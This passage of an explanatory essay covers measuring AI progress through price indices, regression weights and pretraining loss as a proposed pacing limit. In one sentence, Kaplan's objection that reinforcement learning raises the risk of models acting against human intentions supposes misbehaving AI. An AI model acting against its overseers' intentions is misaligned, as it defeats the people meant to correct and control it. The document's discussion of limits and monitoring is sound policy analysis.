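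Nesov also argues that some improvements to training stop helping. A better way of filtering data, for example, may be of little use to a larger model that needs more data than the filter lets through. Other improvements last, as the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM suggests. Growth of 26 times a year compounds to about 17,600 times over three years, but that total is too high for any single kind of work if part of each year's gain is temporary or confined to one domain.

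#### When new products arrive

Price statisticians have to deal with new products as well as changing shares. Zhu compared two ways of doing this for AI services. One is a matched-model index, which follows the price of each model while it stays on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell by only 0.07 a year in log price, because the prices of existing models barely moved. Most of the improvement came from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpassed.

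A hedonic index captures that improvement by relating price to quality. In simplified form,

ln(price) = month effect + β × capability

The month effects measure how the price of a fixed level of capability changes over time. They fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40%. Half of the total change came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini entered the data. The result therefore depended largely on how new models were treated. Likewise, an effective-compute series would be most sensitive to the linking method when important new benchmarks were added.

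The hedonic method can't supply neutral weights for benchmarks, because the capability score it uses is itself a composite of benchmarks. Weighting domains by spending avoids this circularity, but early progress in a domain would hardly count, because people spend almost nothing on AI for work it can't yet do. If AI then became very cheap in that domain, spending there might fall and reduce the domain's weight again.

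Lewis still considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. The amount people will pay for an upgrade reflects its value to them, though not how much more capable the model is. But extrapolating revenue can also give absurd results. One commenter on Lewis's post noted that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

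### Weights for one purpose

Someone who wants to predict when AI will automate AI research has little use for the task mix of a law firm or the spending of all AI customers. The best weights for that purpose would reflect how much each skill contributes to research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, has suggested tracking how much AI speeds up AI development, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). With enough measurements of that speed-up, a researcher could estimate the weights from a regression:

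speed-up = β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + βₙCₙ + constant

Each C is a capability score in one domain, and each β shows how much that score adds to the prediction. Splitting a test in two divides its coefficient between the halves and barely changes the prediction. If a score is rescaled so that its values double, its coefficient halves.

A known purpose can also help determine how to space scores, which no other rule does. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it gets almost every input right, with a system for making scientific breakthroughs, which could be transformative even with a low success rate. The most important improvement is from 99% to 99.9% for the autopilot and from 0% to 1% for the scientific system. A forecaster can try several transformations of the scores and keep the one that best predicts the outcome.

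The obstacle is a lack of outcomes to predict. Lewis notes that METR's studies found that AI changed software engineers' speed by anywhere from about −20% to +20%, with many caveats, while time horizons rose from roughly one hour to five. A handful of noisy results can't determine separate coefficients for mathematics, coding, knowledge and agentic work. The coefficients may also change as automation advances. Once AI can write all the code for an experiment, better judgement about which experiments to run may add much more than better coding.

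### Predicting text instead of answering questions

Another option is to replace benchmarks with a measure of how well language models predict the next token of text they have not seen, which is the task they learn during pretraining. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this as a common measure for AI developers. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and would not cross them until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

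If p is the probability a model gives to each correct token, the two standard measures are

loss = average of −ln p, and perplexity = exp(loss)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, and lower values are better for both.

Loss does well on the three formal demands. Splitting the text into two files leaves the average unchanged, as long as every token still counts equally. Models that tie on loss also tie on perplexity. Loss on a text doesn't saturate the way a test score does, although nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, observes that loss has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

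#### What loss leaves out

In a December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index, according to ifeng (凤凰网). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

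These gaps are large in terms of compute. If Anthropic's index has the same units as the ECI, where one unit of log compute adds about 4 points, the difference between GPT-4o and o1 corresponds to roughly 50 times the compute. The difference in their loss corresponds to almost no extra compute.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress in open-weight reasoning models a loss-based measure would miss. Among these models, ECI scores at the same perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If a loss-based measure missed the same share of the overall growth of 26 times a year, it would show growth of only about 5 times a year. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading closed models.

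Kaplan's other two objections concern the use of loss as a limit. Developers could change training to worsen the loss without weakening the model, and they could shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also think developers could game the measure. They note that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think a limit on perplexity is worthwhile, though not as good as other proposals.

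#### The choice of text

Even as a measure of pretraining alone, loss requires someone to choose a text. OpenAI measures it on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Anthropic uses different data and different units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains. For a mixture of code and web pages,

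loss = (share of code × loss on code) + (share of web pages × loss on web pages)

The shares of each kind of text are weights, like those in a benchmark index. They matter because Roberts and colleagues found that loss on web text tracks knowledge, while loss on code tracks programming. Ivanov's result is somewhat reassuring, since it barely changed whether the text was code, web pages or a mixture. But it concerns progress at a fixed perplexity, so it doesn't establish that the compute needed to match a new model's loss grows equally fast on every kind of text.

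### Reporting a range over domains

Some of these rules give weights that suit a particular question, but none suits every question. Researchers can avoid choosing weights by publishing a separate growth rate for each domain, so that readers can apply their own. Because ln G is an average, any choice of weights gives a growth rate between those of the slowest and fastest domains.

Estimates of GPT-4's lead over Llama 2 on the three benchmarks ranged from 7 to 29 times the compute. Averaging the logarithms of these estimates with equal weights gives about 13 times. Someone who saw only that average wouldn't know that different weights could roughly halve or double it.

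A range of estimates across domains differs from a confidence interval. More data would make each domain's estimate more precise, but the range would remain if the true rates differed. Researchers should therefore report the statistical uncertainty for each domain alongside the range.

Statistical noise also widens the range of estimates. Suppose ten domains all have the same true growth rate, but each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 in natural log units. The highest and lowest estimates would typically differ by a factor of nearly 5. Dividing the same benchmarks into more domains would widen the range further. Researchers need to fix the list of domains in advance and check whether the differences between them exceed what chance would produce.

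A wider range is less useful to people who need one number. Effective compute takes 4.6 years to grow 1,000-fold at the invented rate for knowledge, but 1.7 years at the rate for mathematics. A forecaster who enters both rates into a model of AI progress may get two very different dates for the same milestone. Developers who agree on a shared limit have a harder problem, because they need a single threshold that everyone can check. They could apply the limit to the fastest-growing dangerous domain, but that might halt work whose risks were still low. Using an average would allow more work to continue, but it could hide rapid progress in the domain that matters most.
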